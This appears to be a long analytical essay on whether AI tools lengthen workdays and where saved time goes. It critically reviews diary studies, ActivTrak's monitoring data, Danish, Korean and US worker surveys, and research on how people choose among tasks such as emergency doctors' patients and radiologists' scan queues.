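*AI and the Extended Workday* uses diaries from 124,385 people between 2004 and 2023, excluding the technology industry. The diaries don't show who used AI, so the study scores each person by how exposed their occupation is to it.

To build the score, the researchers took the most-cited 1% of AI patents from each year. They had one of OpenAI's GPT models rate, from 1 to 10, how closely each patent matched the tasks in each occupation's official description. They then added up the ratings over five years of patents and ranked the occupations. Management analysts come near the top and barbers near the bottom. Scores from a more conventional text comparison correlated only moderately with these (0.51) but led to similar results.

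For the period around ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the study uses a different exposure score, based on how many of an occupation's tasks ChatGPT could help with. It compares how hours changed from 2022 to 2023 in more and less exposed occupations. An increase in exposure from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week.

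The longer-run estimates are smaller. From 2004 to 2023, the same difference in exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 hours after controlling for lasting differences between occupations. The lost leisure was mostly time spent relaxing, socialising and travelling, while screen time hardly changed.

The study attributes the longer hours partly to AI making each hour of work more productive, which was also part of the explanation for the technology company's staff. It adds that employers can use AI to monitor staff more closely, and that workers with little bargaining power can't turn higher productivity into time off. Hours did rise more where a few employers dominated the local job market. After ChatGPT's release, hours rose only in occupations where people had been working less than 45 hours a week.

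The estimate for 2023 seems too large to be the effect of people using ChatGPT. Even in 2026, fewer than half of workers in most occupations use generative AI, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). Suppose that in 2023 half the people in a more exposed occupation used ChatGPT and nobody in a less exposed one did. If all the extra hours came from users, each would have had to add 3.75 / 0.5 = 7.5 hours a week, nearly a whole working day, within about a year of ChatGPT's release. A smaller, more realistic gap in use would make the figure higher.

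People who didn't use ChatGPT may also have worked longer, for instance to keep up with colleagues who did. But it seems more likely that something else changed in the exposed occupations. The study controls for changes that affected a whole industry or state, but not for one that affected office jobs in every industry. Remote work is an obvious candidate, because many of the jobs most exposed to AI can be done from home, and employers were still revising their rules on remote work in 2023. *The Allocation of Time and Remote Work* (Makridis, 2023) uses the same survey to study how people in such jobs rearranged their time after 2020.

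The long-run figure of 1.15 hours depends less on any single year, but it mostly reflects older technology. The patents behind it include one from 2000 for handwritten notes and one from 2002 for auto-completing text, which are poor guides to the effect of a chatbot.

The Copilot trial, in which users did slightly less out-of-hours work, is better evidence about what happens to a worker who gets such a tool while most of her colleagues don't. It would not detect pressure that builds up once a whole occupation has AI. The diaries could detect that pressure, but they would also reflect everything else that affected the occupation in the same years.

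### Reports of longer days among heavy AI users

In early November 2026, several news outlets reported that people who use AI work up to 90 minutes longer a day. The stories came from a single press release, ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), published on 29 October. ActivTrak sells software that records what employees do on their computers and markets it as a way to measure the effect of AI. Its data are observations of actual behaviour, but the company chose the comparison and stands to gain if the subject seems urgent.

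The company analysed 9,140 office workers at 467 firms from April to September 2026. AI users' days lasted 8.4 to 9.1 hours on average, depending on how much they used it, compared with 7.6 hours for non-users. As Tech Times' *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) points out, these are spans of the day and not necessarily hours of active work. Someone who starts at 8 a.m., leaves at 4 p.m. to collect her children and answers one email at 8:30 p.m. has a span of 12.5 hours. Wilkins (2026), however, calls the same figure the "average active workday" in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*.

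Wilkins also attributes the whole range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours to heavy users, who used AI for more than 45 minutes a day over at least five sessions. The other published figures suggest that heavy users were at the bottom of the range. They spent 32.3% of their day outside scheduled hours, against 31.9% for non-users, and did 18 minutes more after-hours work. That difference would have been about 31 minutes if their days had lasted 9.1 hours, and about 17 minutes if they had lasted 8.4. This is only a rough check, because multiplying an average percentage by an average day length doesn't always give the true average. If it is right, people who used AI less had the longest days, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI makes days longer.

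Gabriela Mauch, who heads ActivTrak's research arm, said that AI "contributes to longer workdays". But people who are already busy have more reason to try a tool that promises to save time, and their jobs may involve more of the writing and analysis that AI is good at. *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day* (Gil, 2026) lists this among the possible explanations, along with the time it takes to sort through bad AI output.

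A longer workday can also make someone a heavy user even if they use AI at the same rate. Someone who uses AI for six minutes in every hour reaches 42 minutes on a seven-hour day and counts as a regular user, but reaches 54 minutes on a nine-hour day and counts as a heavy one. Classifying people by total minutes would therefore link AI to long days even if AI had no effect on anybody's hours.

The 90-minute difference looks stranger beside the company's other reports. In an earlier one, when 58% of employees used AI, users' days were only eight minutes longer than non-users', according to HRTech Cube's *Workers Boost Productivity with Shorter, Efficient Days*. In ActivTrak's March 2026 report, *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), the share was 80% and the average day was slightly shorter, at 8 hours 44 minutes. October's AI users were close to that average, but its non-users,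 at 7 hours 36 minutes, were more than an hour below it. The samples differ, but the people who still don't use AI may be an unusual group, perhaps with more part-timers or lighter jobs.

The March report also followed 10,584 people for 180 days before and after they started using AI. Their time in every category of work software rose by at least 27%, and their time on email roughly doubled. Fortune (2026) repeated the company's conclusion that "AI does not reduce workloads". Following the same people is better than comparing users with non-users, but these increases are too large to be a believable effect of AI. Someone who had spent six hours a day in these programs would now spend more than seven and a half, while the average workday was getting shorter. A new job or a promotion could explain both the extra email and the decision to start using AI, and the report gives no matching figures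 for people who didn't start. Email time fell in the Copilot trial, which included a comparison group without AI.

ActivTrak's records cover more than a thousand organisations, enough for a much better comparison. Some of those firms must have given AI to all their staff on a particular date. Researchers could compare everyone at those firms, including the people who ignored the tool, with staff at similar firms that had not yet introduced AI. That would at least prevent busy people from choosing their way into the AI group.

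## Surveys that ask where the saved time went

Monitoring software can show that an employee opened a spreadsheet at three o'clock, but not that she had time for it because a chatbot had drafted her report. She may know that, so researchers can ask. Two teams have surveyed large samples of workers, and their findings seem to conflict. In Denmark, most people who save time with chatbots said they would spend it on other tasks, but in Korea the researchers concluded that workers mainly take it as leisure at work.

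### What Danish workers expect to do with the time

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software development, marketing, teaching and office work. In late 2024, Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. About 25,000 of them, at 7,000 workplaces, completed the questionnaire.

With a response rate that low, chatbot enthusiasts might have been more likely to reply. To check, the researchers randomly varied the prize that respondents could win, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes attracted additional respondents, who had used chatbots about as much as the others. But even the largest prize raised the response rate by only about three percentage points, so the researchers could learn little from the check about the many people who never replied.

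The question about saved time began "If AI chatbots save time on a task, do you expect to:" and offered four answers. The table shows how many chose each answer, among users who had said that chatbots save them time.

| Answer | All 11 occupations | Software developers | Customer support | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Complete more of the same tasks" | 29.4% | 36.8% | 37.1% | 15.2% |
| "Spend more time on other tasks" | 84.7% | 83.7% | 77.6% | 84.5% |
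| "Take more breaks" | 7.2% | 7.9% | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| "Take more leisure time" | 5.8% | 8.2% | 7.8% | 4.3% |

The percentages add up to 127%, so some people must have chosen more than one answer. Humlum and Vestergaard describe the answers as what users do with the saved time, but the question asks what users expect to do with it. People who already save time with chatbots presumably answered partly from experience, so their answers are probably better than guesses.

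The Danish version helps distinguish the last two answers. "Leisure time" translates *fritid*, which the same questionnaire uses for chatbot use outside work. "More leisure time" therefore probably means a shorter day, and "more breaks" is the closest match to on-the-job leisure, although neither answer covers working at a slower pace.

The differences between occupations fit the economic models quite well. Software developers and customer support staff, whose work rarely runs out, were more than twice as likely as teachers to expect to do more of the same work.

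### The new tasks that chatbots create

Humlum and Vestergaard also asked whether chatbots had increased people's workload. About 8% of users reported new types of task even when their employer did not encourage chatbots, supply one or offer training. The share was roughly 17% where employers did at least one of these things.

Respondents described the new tasks in their own words, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into groups. About 42% of the tasks that involved AI were content production, such as prompting a chatbot for product descriptions. Another 35% were oversight, which includes checking AI output and making sure that people use AI legally and ethically. The remaining quarter or so were integration, such as adapting a coding assistant to a particular project.

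Some of this is not a new use for freed time, since producing product descriptions now includes prompting the AI and correcting its output. Some of the new work also fell on people who had saved no time. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot for work, 10% reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and dealing with pupils' use of it.

Between 9% and 47% of the new tasks, depending on the occupation, had no direct connection with AI, such as meeting customers and "taking over tasks due to freed-up time". These tasks are probably the survey's best evidence that saved time went to new work, because people had already started doing them.

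Evidence from the rest of Europe is harder to interpret. Henseke used the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, in which interviewers asked roughly 36,600 workers in 35 countries whether technology had removed some of their tasks and whether it had created new ones. Overall, 24% reported lost tasks and 34% reported new ones. AI users were 13 percentage points more likely to report lost tasks than similar workers who did not use AI, and 10 points more likely to report new ones.

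But people whose jobs are already changing may be quicker to try AI. Henseke therefore tested whether the occupations most exposed to AI had changed most in the countries where AI use is common, as they should have if AI changes people's tasks. This comparison showed no detectable effect on either lost or new tasks.

However, the estimate is too imprecise to contradict the Danish survey. If an occupation went from having no AI users to having only AI users, the share of people with new tasks could have fallen by as much as 23 percentage points or risen by as much as 43. The Danish figures of 8% and 17% are well within that range. The European question was also about technology in general, and only 12% of the workers used AI at the time.

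### Pay and hours in the official records

Statistics Denmark linked the questionnaires to monthly records of each person's pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard used the records to compare chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Users earned about 9% more than non-users if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4% more if not, but they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Two years after the release, chatbot use had made no detectable difference to pay or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%.

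The result for hours limits how much of the saved time can have gone into a shorter working week. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated the saving by combining how often people used chatbots with how much time they said they saved on those days. They counted a saving of between 15 minutes and an hour as 37.5 minutes, which is 7.8% of an eight-hour day for a daily user and 1.6% of the week for someone who used a chatbot once a week. The average saving was 3% of working hours, ranging from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing staff. If users had taken all of this time off and recorded it, their recorded hours would have fallen by about 3%, and the estimates rule out a fall that large.

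Workers could still have gone home early without any record of it. For salaried staff, the records probably show contracted hours, so a person who leaves at three on Friday still counts as working until five.

The 85% who chose "other tasks" were not asked whether those tasks were worth more, so their answers don't show that AI frees people for higher-value work. There is no sign of higher-value work in workers' pay, and 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. Chatbots had made the job more satisfying for 20% of users, by their own account. The best evidence for higher-value work is that 53% said the quality of their work had improved, but this may be because the chatbot helped with a task, not because it saved time.

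The records do show that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since November 2022. Earnings grew about 12 percentage points faster for those who changed than for other Danish workers. Chatbots may have helped them do work they lacked the expertise for. Or the move may have come first, and people who had just started an unfamiliar job may have had more reason to use a chatbot.

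### How the Korean survey calculates leisure

Suh and Oh, economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 workers from all occupations in May and June 2025. About 37% had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and they said it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average. Around half of them reported almost no change, while a few reported saving more than 20%.

Suh and Oh asked people for their total weekly hours and then for their actual working hours, without breaks and idle time. They counted the difference as on-the-job leisure, so nobody had to say whether they rested more because of AI. Someone who is at work for 40 hours and works for 36 of them has four hours of leisure, or 10% of her time there.

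Suh and Oh report that AI raised this share by 1.3 percentage points among users. They surveyed people only once, so this figure depends on respondents' own estimates of how AI had changed the time their tasks took.

A remainder of this kind also includes any errors in the other estimates. Respondents chose their main tasks from a list for their occupation and estimated the time saved on each. A worker might save half an hour on a listed task and spend it helping a colleague, which is not on her list. The half hour will then look like leisure unless she remembers to include it in her working hours. People may also disagree about whether waiting for an AI to finish counts as idle time.

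Even taken at face value, the increase in leisure is smaller than Suh and Oh suggest when they write that workers take the gains "primarily as on-the-job leisure". For the person with 36 working hours in a 40-hour week, a 3.8% saving is 82 minutes, and the increase in leisure, 1.3% of her time at work, is 31 minutes. Leisure would account for a little under 40% of the time saved. Averages of percentages don't convert exactly into minutes, but the error would have to be large for leisure to make up most of the saving.

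### What counts as an hour saved

Suh and Oh's other evidence is that users who saved more time did not report larger increases in output. They asked users to rate their current output, counting their output before AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the two rise together perfectly.

This is weak evidence of leisure because people can mean different things when they report time saved. The office worker's six reports now take her 10 hours instead of 12. The table shows how many hours the tool has saved her under three definitions, both if she stops at six reports and if she keeps writing for 12 hours.

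| Definition of time saved | Six reports in 10 hours | 7.2 reports in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the hours she spends on reports | 2 | 0 |
| Hours she no longer needs for six reports | 2 | 2 |
| Extra hours she would need without AI | 2 | 2.4 |

The St. Louis Fed survey, by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, uses the definition in the last row. Its question holds output fixed, but at the level the worker reached with AI, so the answer is larger if she used the saved time to produce more. It can be much larger if she did a task she would otherwise have skipped. By this definition, the engineer whose dashboard took half an hour instead of eight hours saved seven and a half hours, even though she would not have built it without AI.

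Suh and Oh asked how AI had changed the weekly hours workers spent on each task, which is closest to the definition in the top row. Two workers who became equally fast could therefore give different answers. One who puts all her saved time back into the same task would report no saving and higher output, while one who stops early would report a saving and no extra output.

A correlation near zero between time saved and output could arise if AI left everybody's output unchanged, but also if it raised output a good deal for half of them. In a hypothetical office, four workers each wrote six reports in 12 hours before they had an AI tool. With the tool, Anna still writes six in 12 hours, Ben writes six in 10 hours, Clara writes 7.2 in 12 hours, and Dan writes 7.2 in 10 hours. Ben and Dan have saved time, and Clara and Dan have produced more. Across the four, the correlation between time saved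 and output is exactly zero, yet average output has risen by 10%.

Errors in people's answers would push the correlation towards zero as well, and such errors seem likely, given that METR's developers could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower. The answers about output are also rather strange, because more than a third of the users said their output had fallen since they started using AI. Some blamed their inexperience with the tools, but others may have understood "individual output" as the part of the work they did without AI.

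### Whether the Korean workers moved to more fulfilling tasks

Suh and Oh used people's ratings of their tasks to calculate how the share of time spent on fulfilling tasks had changed. The share rose in some occupations and fell in others, so AI did not consistently move Korean workers towards fulfilling work.

The result probably depends on which task AI speeds up. A single task typically accounted for about 70% of the time a user saved. The rest of the week will look more fulfilling if that task was filling in forms, and less fulfilling if it was writing that the worker enjoyed.

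The share of working time spent on fulfilling tasks can also rise without anyone spending more time on them. Suppose a worker spends 20 hours on tasks she finds fulfilling and 20 on tasks she doesn't. If AI saves her two hours on the other tasks and she spends those hours resting, she still does 20 hours of fulfilling work, but its share of her working time rises from 50% to 53% (20 of 38 hours).

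Workers who saved more time reported a slightly greater improvement in job satisfaction, even when Suh and Oh held the change in output constant. On a scale from −5 to 5, the average time saving of 3.8% goes with an improvement of about 0.15 points.

### Why the two surveys disagree

Workers saved similar amounts of time in both surveys, about 3% of working hours in Denmark and 3.8% in Korea, so the amount saved doesn't explain the difference in results. But the surveys counted different things. Humlum and Vestergaard counted people and let them choose several answers, so a teacher who saves five minutes a week has the same weight as a marketer who saves five hours. Someone who spends most of her saved time on other tasks and a little on longer breaks could choose both.

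This helps to explain why so many Danes chose other tasks, but not why so few chose rest. Respondents could choose several answers, which made it easier to add "more breaks", yet no more than 13% chose breaks or leisure time. For leisure to take up nearly 40% of the saved time in Denmark, as it seems to have done in Korea, those 13% would have to save about four times as much time as the other users and spend all of it resting. The differences between occupations give little sign of this. Marketing staff save almost nine times as much of their working time as teachers, but were only slightly more likely to choose breaks or leisure.

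A better explanation is that people are reluctant to say that they use AI to rest, or do not think of an easier day as resting. To report extra breaks, the Danish respondents had to choose an answer that credited AI with them, whereas the Koreans gave two numbers and the researchers subtracted one from the other. Wording can also make rest sound like a sensible choice. Royle's *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* reports a poll commissioned by the video-call company Zoom that also asked about missed lunch breaks. In it, 80% of workers using AI said they would spend the saved time on a genuine break.

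Researchers could easily test how much the wording matters by giving a random half of the respondents an extra answer, such as "work at a more comfortable pace", and seeing how many people choose it and which other answers lose support. They could also ask the same people both the Danish question and the Korean questions about hours. If those who expect to spend the saved time on other tasks also have more idle time at work, the Danish figure for rest is too low.

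Suh and Oh favour a different explanation, that many Korean workers have fixed output targets and so have nothing to gain from producing more. This is plausible, but they did not ask about targets. A fixed target also leads to leisure only if it covers the whole job. Danish teachers have a fixed number of lessons to prepare, and most of those who save time expect to spend it on the rest of their work. The explanation would be more convincing if Korean workers with a target for the whole job had gained more leisure than those without one.

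The surveys otherwise differ only in country, date and choice of workers. The Korean survey took place about half a year later and covered every kind of job, including manual work. If Korean employees have less freedom to leave early, they would spend more of their saved time idle at the office. Neither survey measured this, and it would not explain why so few Danes chose breaks.

The two results are closer than they appear from their summaries. In both countries, most of the saved time probably went to something other than rest. The Danish survey very likely understates how much time went into making the workday easier, and the Korean calculation may count some unlisted work as leisure. The true share for rest could be anywhere between the two figures, and perhaps above the Korean one if Korean workers also hesitated to admit how long they are idle.

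### What the surveys of 2026 measure

The newest American surveys cover better AI tools, but they have more data on how much time people save than on what they do with it. According to US Census Bureau figures in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*, about 55% of workers use AI on the job, and around a third of those say it cuts the time their assignments take by one to two hours.

*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports a July survey in which the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed Americans about ten common tasks. Workers said the task took less time in 37% of cases when AI helped with part of it, and in 53% of cases when AI did most or all of it. In about one case in six, they said the task took longer than before.

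When a task takes longer with AI, the worker may be struggling with the tool, or she may be doing more of the task, or doing it better, because AI has made the extra effort worthwhile. Epoch AI mentions both possibilities. To tell these apart, the survey would have had to ask about output as well as time, as Suh and Oh did.

The time AI saves may belong to someone other than the person using it. In the same survey, one in five workers said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Suppose a manager used to send figures to an analyst and now gives them to an AI. The analyst has three hours less work, but the manager may have 20 minutes more because she has to check the results. If a researcher asked her how much time AI saves her, she would correctly say that it takes up more of her time. A survey of AI users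 would miss the analyst's three hours if the analyst doesn't use AI.

Time savings are also very unequal. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers, from the summer of 2026. A third of the workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. People chose to join the online sample, so the exact shares may be off, but the inequality is too large to be an accident of sampling.

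Surveys that count how many people choose each use of their saved time can misrepresent where most of the hours go. Suppose 90 of 100 users save an hour a week each and spend it on email, while the other 10 save 10 hours a week each and spend them on new projects. A survey would report that 90% of users put their saved time into email, although more than half of the saved hours went into new projects. Asking people to divide their saved hours among the uses would avoid this, provided they can estimate those hours.

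Lazer and colleagues also found evidence on who decides how saved time is used. Among people who said that almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66% said their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available. Where only a few colleagues used it, 25% said so. Perhaps managers raise their targets once they see what the tools can do. If so, the fixed targets that Suh and Oh describe, and the leisure that comes with them, may not last. But demanding employers may also be more likely to push AI on everybody, and a single survey can't show which came first. Surveying the same workers again a year later, when more of their colleagues use AI, would give a much better idea.

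Gallup asked about changes in particular activities. In November, Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reported that frequent users spend less time writing and searching for information since they began using AI at work, while most see no change in collaboration. Gallup defines frequent users as people who use AI at least a few times a week, which 30% of American workers do. The pattern matches the Copilot trial, in which people spent less time on email but just as much in meetings. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* similarly observes that the benefits seem to come more in individual tasks than in the way whole organisations work.

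Most of the frequent users also told Gallup that AI had not changed their mental effort. If they were using much of their saved time to make the day easier, more of them would probably have said that work had become less demanding. But they might be taking longer breaks and working just as hard in between. The Korean survey would count those breaks as leisure, while their answer to Gallup about effort would stay the same.

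## How people choose among the tasks that remain

Most Danish workers who save time with chatbots expect to spend it on other tasks, which could mean invoices or a project that has waited for months. Researchers have studied how people choose between waiting tasks, mostly in hospitals and laboratory experiments. Nearly all of these studies involved no AI, so applying their findings to time that AI saves is an inference.

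People often choose tasks because they are easy, short or urgent. In the simplest economic models, by contrast, a worker spends her next hour on whatever is worth most, so she would put the time AI saves her to its best use without any help.

### Easy tasks and short tasks

Emergency doctors often pick their next patient from a shared list. In *Task Selection and Workload*, KC, Staats and colleagues (2020) studied these choices using six years of records from one emergency department. The more patients a doctor was already treating, the more likely she was to pick an easy one next.

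An earlier version of the paper, by KC and colleagues (2017), covers more than 90,000 visits over two years. About 18% of the patients were easy, meaning their condition was less severe. Each extra patient in a doctor's care raised her odds of picking an easy one by 18%. A doctor who starts with an 18% chance of picking an easy patient would have about a 21% chance with one extra patient and about a 30% chance with four.

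Doing the short task first can make sense because it reduces the average wait. Suppose one patient needs half an hour and another needs three hours. If the doctor treats the short case first, the two patients leave after 0.5 and 3.5 hours, an average of 2 hours. In the opposite order, they leave after 3 and 3.5 hours, an average of 3.25. The doctor works for three and a half hours either way, and saves time only if a colleague takes the three-hour case.

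KC and colleagues found that doctors who turned to easy patients when busy got through less work, after adjusting for the complexity of their cases. Their output is easy to misread because they seemed to get through more patients per shift. In the two-year data, the half of the doctors with the stronger tendency to choose easy patients when busy took 5.6% longer per patient on average, after adjusting for difficulty.

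Doctors who chose easier patients may have been slower in the long run because they got less practice with hard cases, which improved doctors' speed more than easy ones did. But doctors who were already slow may also have avoided difficult patients.

It is less clear why people prefer easy tasks when they are busy. In a laboratory experiment in the 2017 version, 232 people copied out a text, and half of them also had to count words in a song. Afterwards, 14% of those with the extra work chose the harder of two word puzzles, compared with 39% of the others. That version attributes the choice to the good feeling of finishing something, although people with the extra work felt less good about the task they had just done. The published version attributes the choice instead to fatigue and a sense of progress. According to Many Co-Authors, a website that records who handled the data in Francesca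 Gino's co-authored papers, Gino was responsible for the laboratory study, and her three co-authors never had its raw data. She had no part in collecting or analysing the hospital data, which are the better evidence.

The hospital result suggests that whether freed time goes to easy or difficult tasks depends on how many tasks a worker has open. If an AI note-taker saves a doctor time and she keeps the same number of patients, she will have fewer open cases at any moment and should take on more difficult ones. If the hospital sends her more patients, she may be as busy as before. Some AI tools could also increase the number of open tasks. A developer who supervises five agents has five pieces of work to keep track of, even if each needs little of her time, and may fill the gaps with easy jobs.

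The length of a gap also affects which task people choose. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a study of nearly 300,000 patients and 62 emergency doctors. The doctors tended to see younger, healthier patients at the end of a shift than at the start. This could be sensible, because a doctor with an hour left may not be able to finish a complicated case. An AI assistant that saves someone five minutes at a time creates gaps throughout the day that are too short for long tasks.

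### The cost of choosing

*Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018) studied 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Each radiologist had their own queue of scans and could take them out of order. They tended to skip ahead to scans that they expected to finish quickly or that resembled the one they had just read, and they did this more as they gained experience.

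Reordering their queues slowed radiologists down, especially when they picked the shortest scan. Scans went to the queues at random, so chance determined whether a radiologist had a tempting short scan further down. This let the researchers separate the effect of reordering from the possibility that slower doctors reorder more.

Ibanez and colleagues estimate in their paper's online appendix that taking a scan out of order added roughly 5 to 10% to the reading time, depending on the method, and that picking the shortest one added about 4% more. The added time shrank with experience. Pearson's *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time* reports a pre-publication estimate that keeping to the queue would have saved the practice 2,494 hours a year and raised its profits by 3%.

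The likely reason is that choosing takes time. Radiologists read scans faster when similar ones happened to arrive one after another, but when they searched for similar scans themselves, the search took more time than the repetition saved.

This is evidence against the argument that workers who are free to choose already make the best use of their hours. The employer could have raised output without new technology by taking away the choice. But a 3% gain in profit is modest, so the argument may still be roughly right for these doctors.

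Unlike the emergency doctors, radiologists who had often reordered their work were no slower later on. This may be because a radiologist eventually has to read the difficult scans in her own queue, while an emergency doctor can leave a difficult patient to a colleague and miss the practice. If so, a worker who spends the time AI saves her on easy tasks loses less practice when she still has to do the hard ones herself.

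Research on auditors described in the Wisconsin School of Business's *The Bias That Makes Tough Audit Tasks Even Tougher* (2026) suggests that putting off difficult work can lower its quality.

### Urgency and pay

A worker could reasonably answer an email that needs a reply by noon before spending an hour on next year's plan, even if the planning is worth much more, because the planning can be done afterwards. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports five experiments designed to rule out sensible explanations like this one for choosing urgent tasks over more important ones.

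In one experiment, 124 people chose between two similar tasks of writing product reviews, one paying three chocolates and the other five. Almost everyone chose five when the tasks differed only in pay. Other participants heard that the three-chocolate task would expire in 10 minutes and the five-chocolate task in 24 hours. According to ScienceAlert, 31% of them chose the task that paid less. Government Executive's *'Urgency Bias' Is Killing Your Productivity* (2018) explains that they had no need to hurry, since the work took only about three minutes. Some people also chose an urgent task for a $20 gift card over a less urgent one for $25.

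The stakes were small, and more than two-thirds of the people offered chocolates still made the better choice. People who felt busy were more likely to choose the urgent task. Ercolano (2018), in *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines*, reports that the tendency to choose the urgent task weakened when the experimenters reminded people of the payoffs as they chose. This suggests that people choose the urgent task more because they forget to compare the payoffs than because they value urgency above money.

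Remote radiologists seem to make that comparison very well. Many of them earn a fee for each scan, however long it takes. Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads* describes a study in which low-priority scans that paid well for the work involved came back sooner, mainly because radiologists picked them up sooner. The hospitals had already prioritized each scan. About two-thirds were "stat" cases, which radiologists should read as soon as they have dealt with the life-threatening ones, according to WVU Today's *As patients wait for imaging results, WVU research links delays* (2023).

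The radiologists' choices fit Holmström and Milgrom's prediction that people put their effort into work that the employer rewards. A salaried office worker isn't paid by the task. She can see which messages are waiting in her inbox, but not what the firm would gain if she improved its planning. The urgency effect should therefore be stronger for her than for someone paid by the scan.

Valuable projects are also often at a disadvantage because their deadlines are far away. *The Mere Deadline Effect* (Zhu et al., 2019) found that a longer deadline makes a goal seem harder, even when the date has nothing to do with the difficulty. People may then put the task off or give up on it. The effect was weaker for well-defined tasks and for people who had done something similar before. A task like "improve our planning by June" is vague and unfamiliar to most people, so a worker with a free hour may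 find it daunting as well as easy to postpone.

### When the work runs out or a colleague asks

A worker who finishes early may have nothing else to do. In a national survey of American employees, about 78% reported idle time at work, and it occurred in every kind of occupation (Brodsky and Amabile, *The Downside of Downtime*, 2018). Brodsky and Amabile estimate that employers pay more than $100 billion a year in wages for idle time (UT Austin News, *The Downside to Downtime at Work*, 2017).

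Brodsky and Amabile also studied how people behave when they expect idle time. In an experiment described in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Idle Hands Not Only the Devil’s Workshop; Cost $100 Billion Annually* (2018), people copied sentences exactly, including the typing errors. Those who would have to sit without a phone or internet access afterwards stretched the task to fill the time, slowing down as the end approached. Those told they could surf the internet when they finished worked faster and more accurately.

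An AI tool might halve the time a worker needs to write a report. If finishing early would make her look idle, she may spend the rest of the morning polishing sentences and then say in a survey that the tool saved her no time. An employer who let her leave when the report was done would probably see a larger saving from the same tool.

Colleagues can also claim the time. In *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, Babcock, Recalde and colleagues (2017) studied work that everyone wants done but would rather leave to someone else, such as writing a report or serving on a committee. This work does little for a person's chances of promotion. They ran experiments with 536 students and 212 other participants in the United States, and examined who volunteered when a university emailed 3,271 academics to ask for committee members.

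Women volunteered more often than men, received more requests and accepted more of them. The experiments suggest that this was because of what people expected of each other, and not simply because women liked the work more. Mapping Ignorance's *Women accept more requests for tasks with low promotability. Why?* explains that everyone expected women to volunteer. This expectation made women more likely to volunteer, men more likely to wait, and both more likely to ask a woman.

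The study did not vary how much spare time people had. But if colleagues know that AI has freed two hours of someone's week, they have another reason to ask her to do work that won't help her get promoted, and women may lose more of their saved time to such requests than men. That work may still be worth a great deal to the firm.

### Whether the enjoyable tasks remain

Workers can choose only among the tasks AI has left them. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well, from a total of 171 tasks across 22 occupations. The workers rated how much freedom and happiness a task gave people, whether it seemed valuable or pointless, and how it affected their relationships and status. The researchers then compared these ratings with a measure of how closely AI patents match each task.

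Workers associated tasks more exposed to AI with novelty, creativity, happiness and freedom, and less exposed tasks with emotional awareness, meeting people and building relationships. This conflicts with the common view that AI takes over the drudgery and leaves the interesting work to people. For example, a designer might lose the sketching she enjoys and keep the client meetings.

The remaining work would be worse in only some ways, and an average across workers can't show which of two people has the better job. Someone who values her relationships with clients may find a week with more meetings fulfilling, while someone who became a designer to draw will probably miss the drawing.

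Exposure to AI also doesn't mean a task disappears. Ranjit and colleagues count a task as exposed if AI could plausibly do it or speed it up a lot. The open-source maintainers who got free access to GitHub Copilot did relatively more coding, which was both the exposed task and the part of the job they liked. If an agent had done all the coding, the same exposure could have left them with less of it. The mixed result in Korea, where time shifted towards fulfilling tasks in some occupations and away from them in others, fits well with the idea that exposure can have either effect.

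The patent measure may be a poor guide to what today's AI agents do. Ranjit and colleagues also used language models to simulate workers' ratings for 10,131 tasks, but these are predictions of what workers would say, not new observations. The study gives serious reason to doubt that automation leaves people with more enjoyable work, but it doesn't show that anyone's job has become less enjoyable.

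### When freed time should drift, and what could redirect it

The table applies these findings to a worker whose AI tool has saved her time. Each row assumes the rest of her situation stays the same.

| Her situation | What she should do with the time | Result that would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| She has more open tasks at once than before | Choose easy tasks more often | Her mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change |
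| She has fewer open tasks at once than before | Take on more hard tasks | She still chooses as many easy ones |
| The time comes in gaps of a few minutes | Do short tasks such as email | She gets as much done on long projects as someone with the same time in one block |
| One task has a close deadline, and she can't see what the others are worth | Do the urgent task | She chooses the most valuable task just as often without the deadline |
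| Her employer rewards one task | Do more of that task | The reward makes no difference |
| She has no other work and mustn't look idle | Stretch the task that AI sped up | She finishes as early as colleagues who may go home |

These situations can also combine. A customer-support agent with a full queue has little chance to drift to other tasks, while a salaried analyst with 30 unread messages and a vague long-term project has much more freedom and probably the most to gain from help choosing.

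Zhu suggests that managers provide that help by dividing a large project into smaller tasks, each with its own close deadline. This would make the valuable work urgent too, and should help most when the project is vague and its final deadline is far away. It should help little if every other task on the list is due just as soon. A reminder of what the project is worth may work as well, but only if the worker sees it while deciding what to do.

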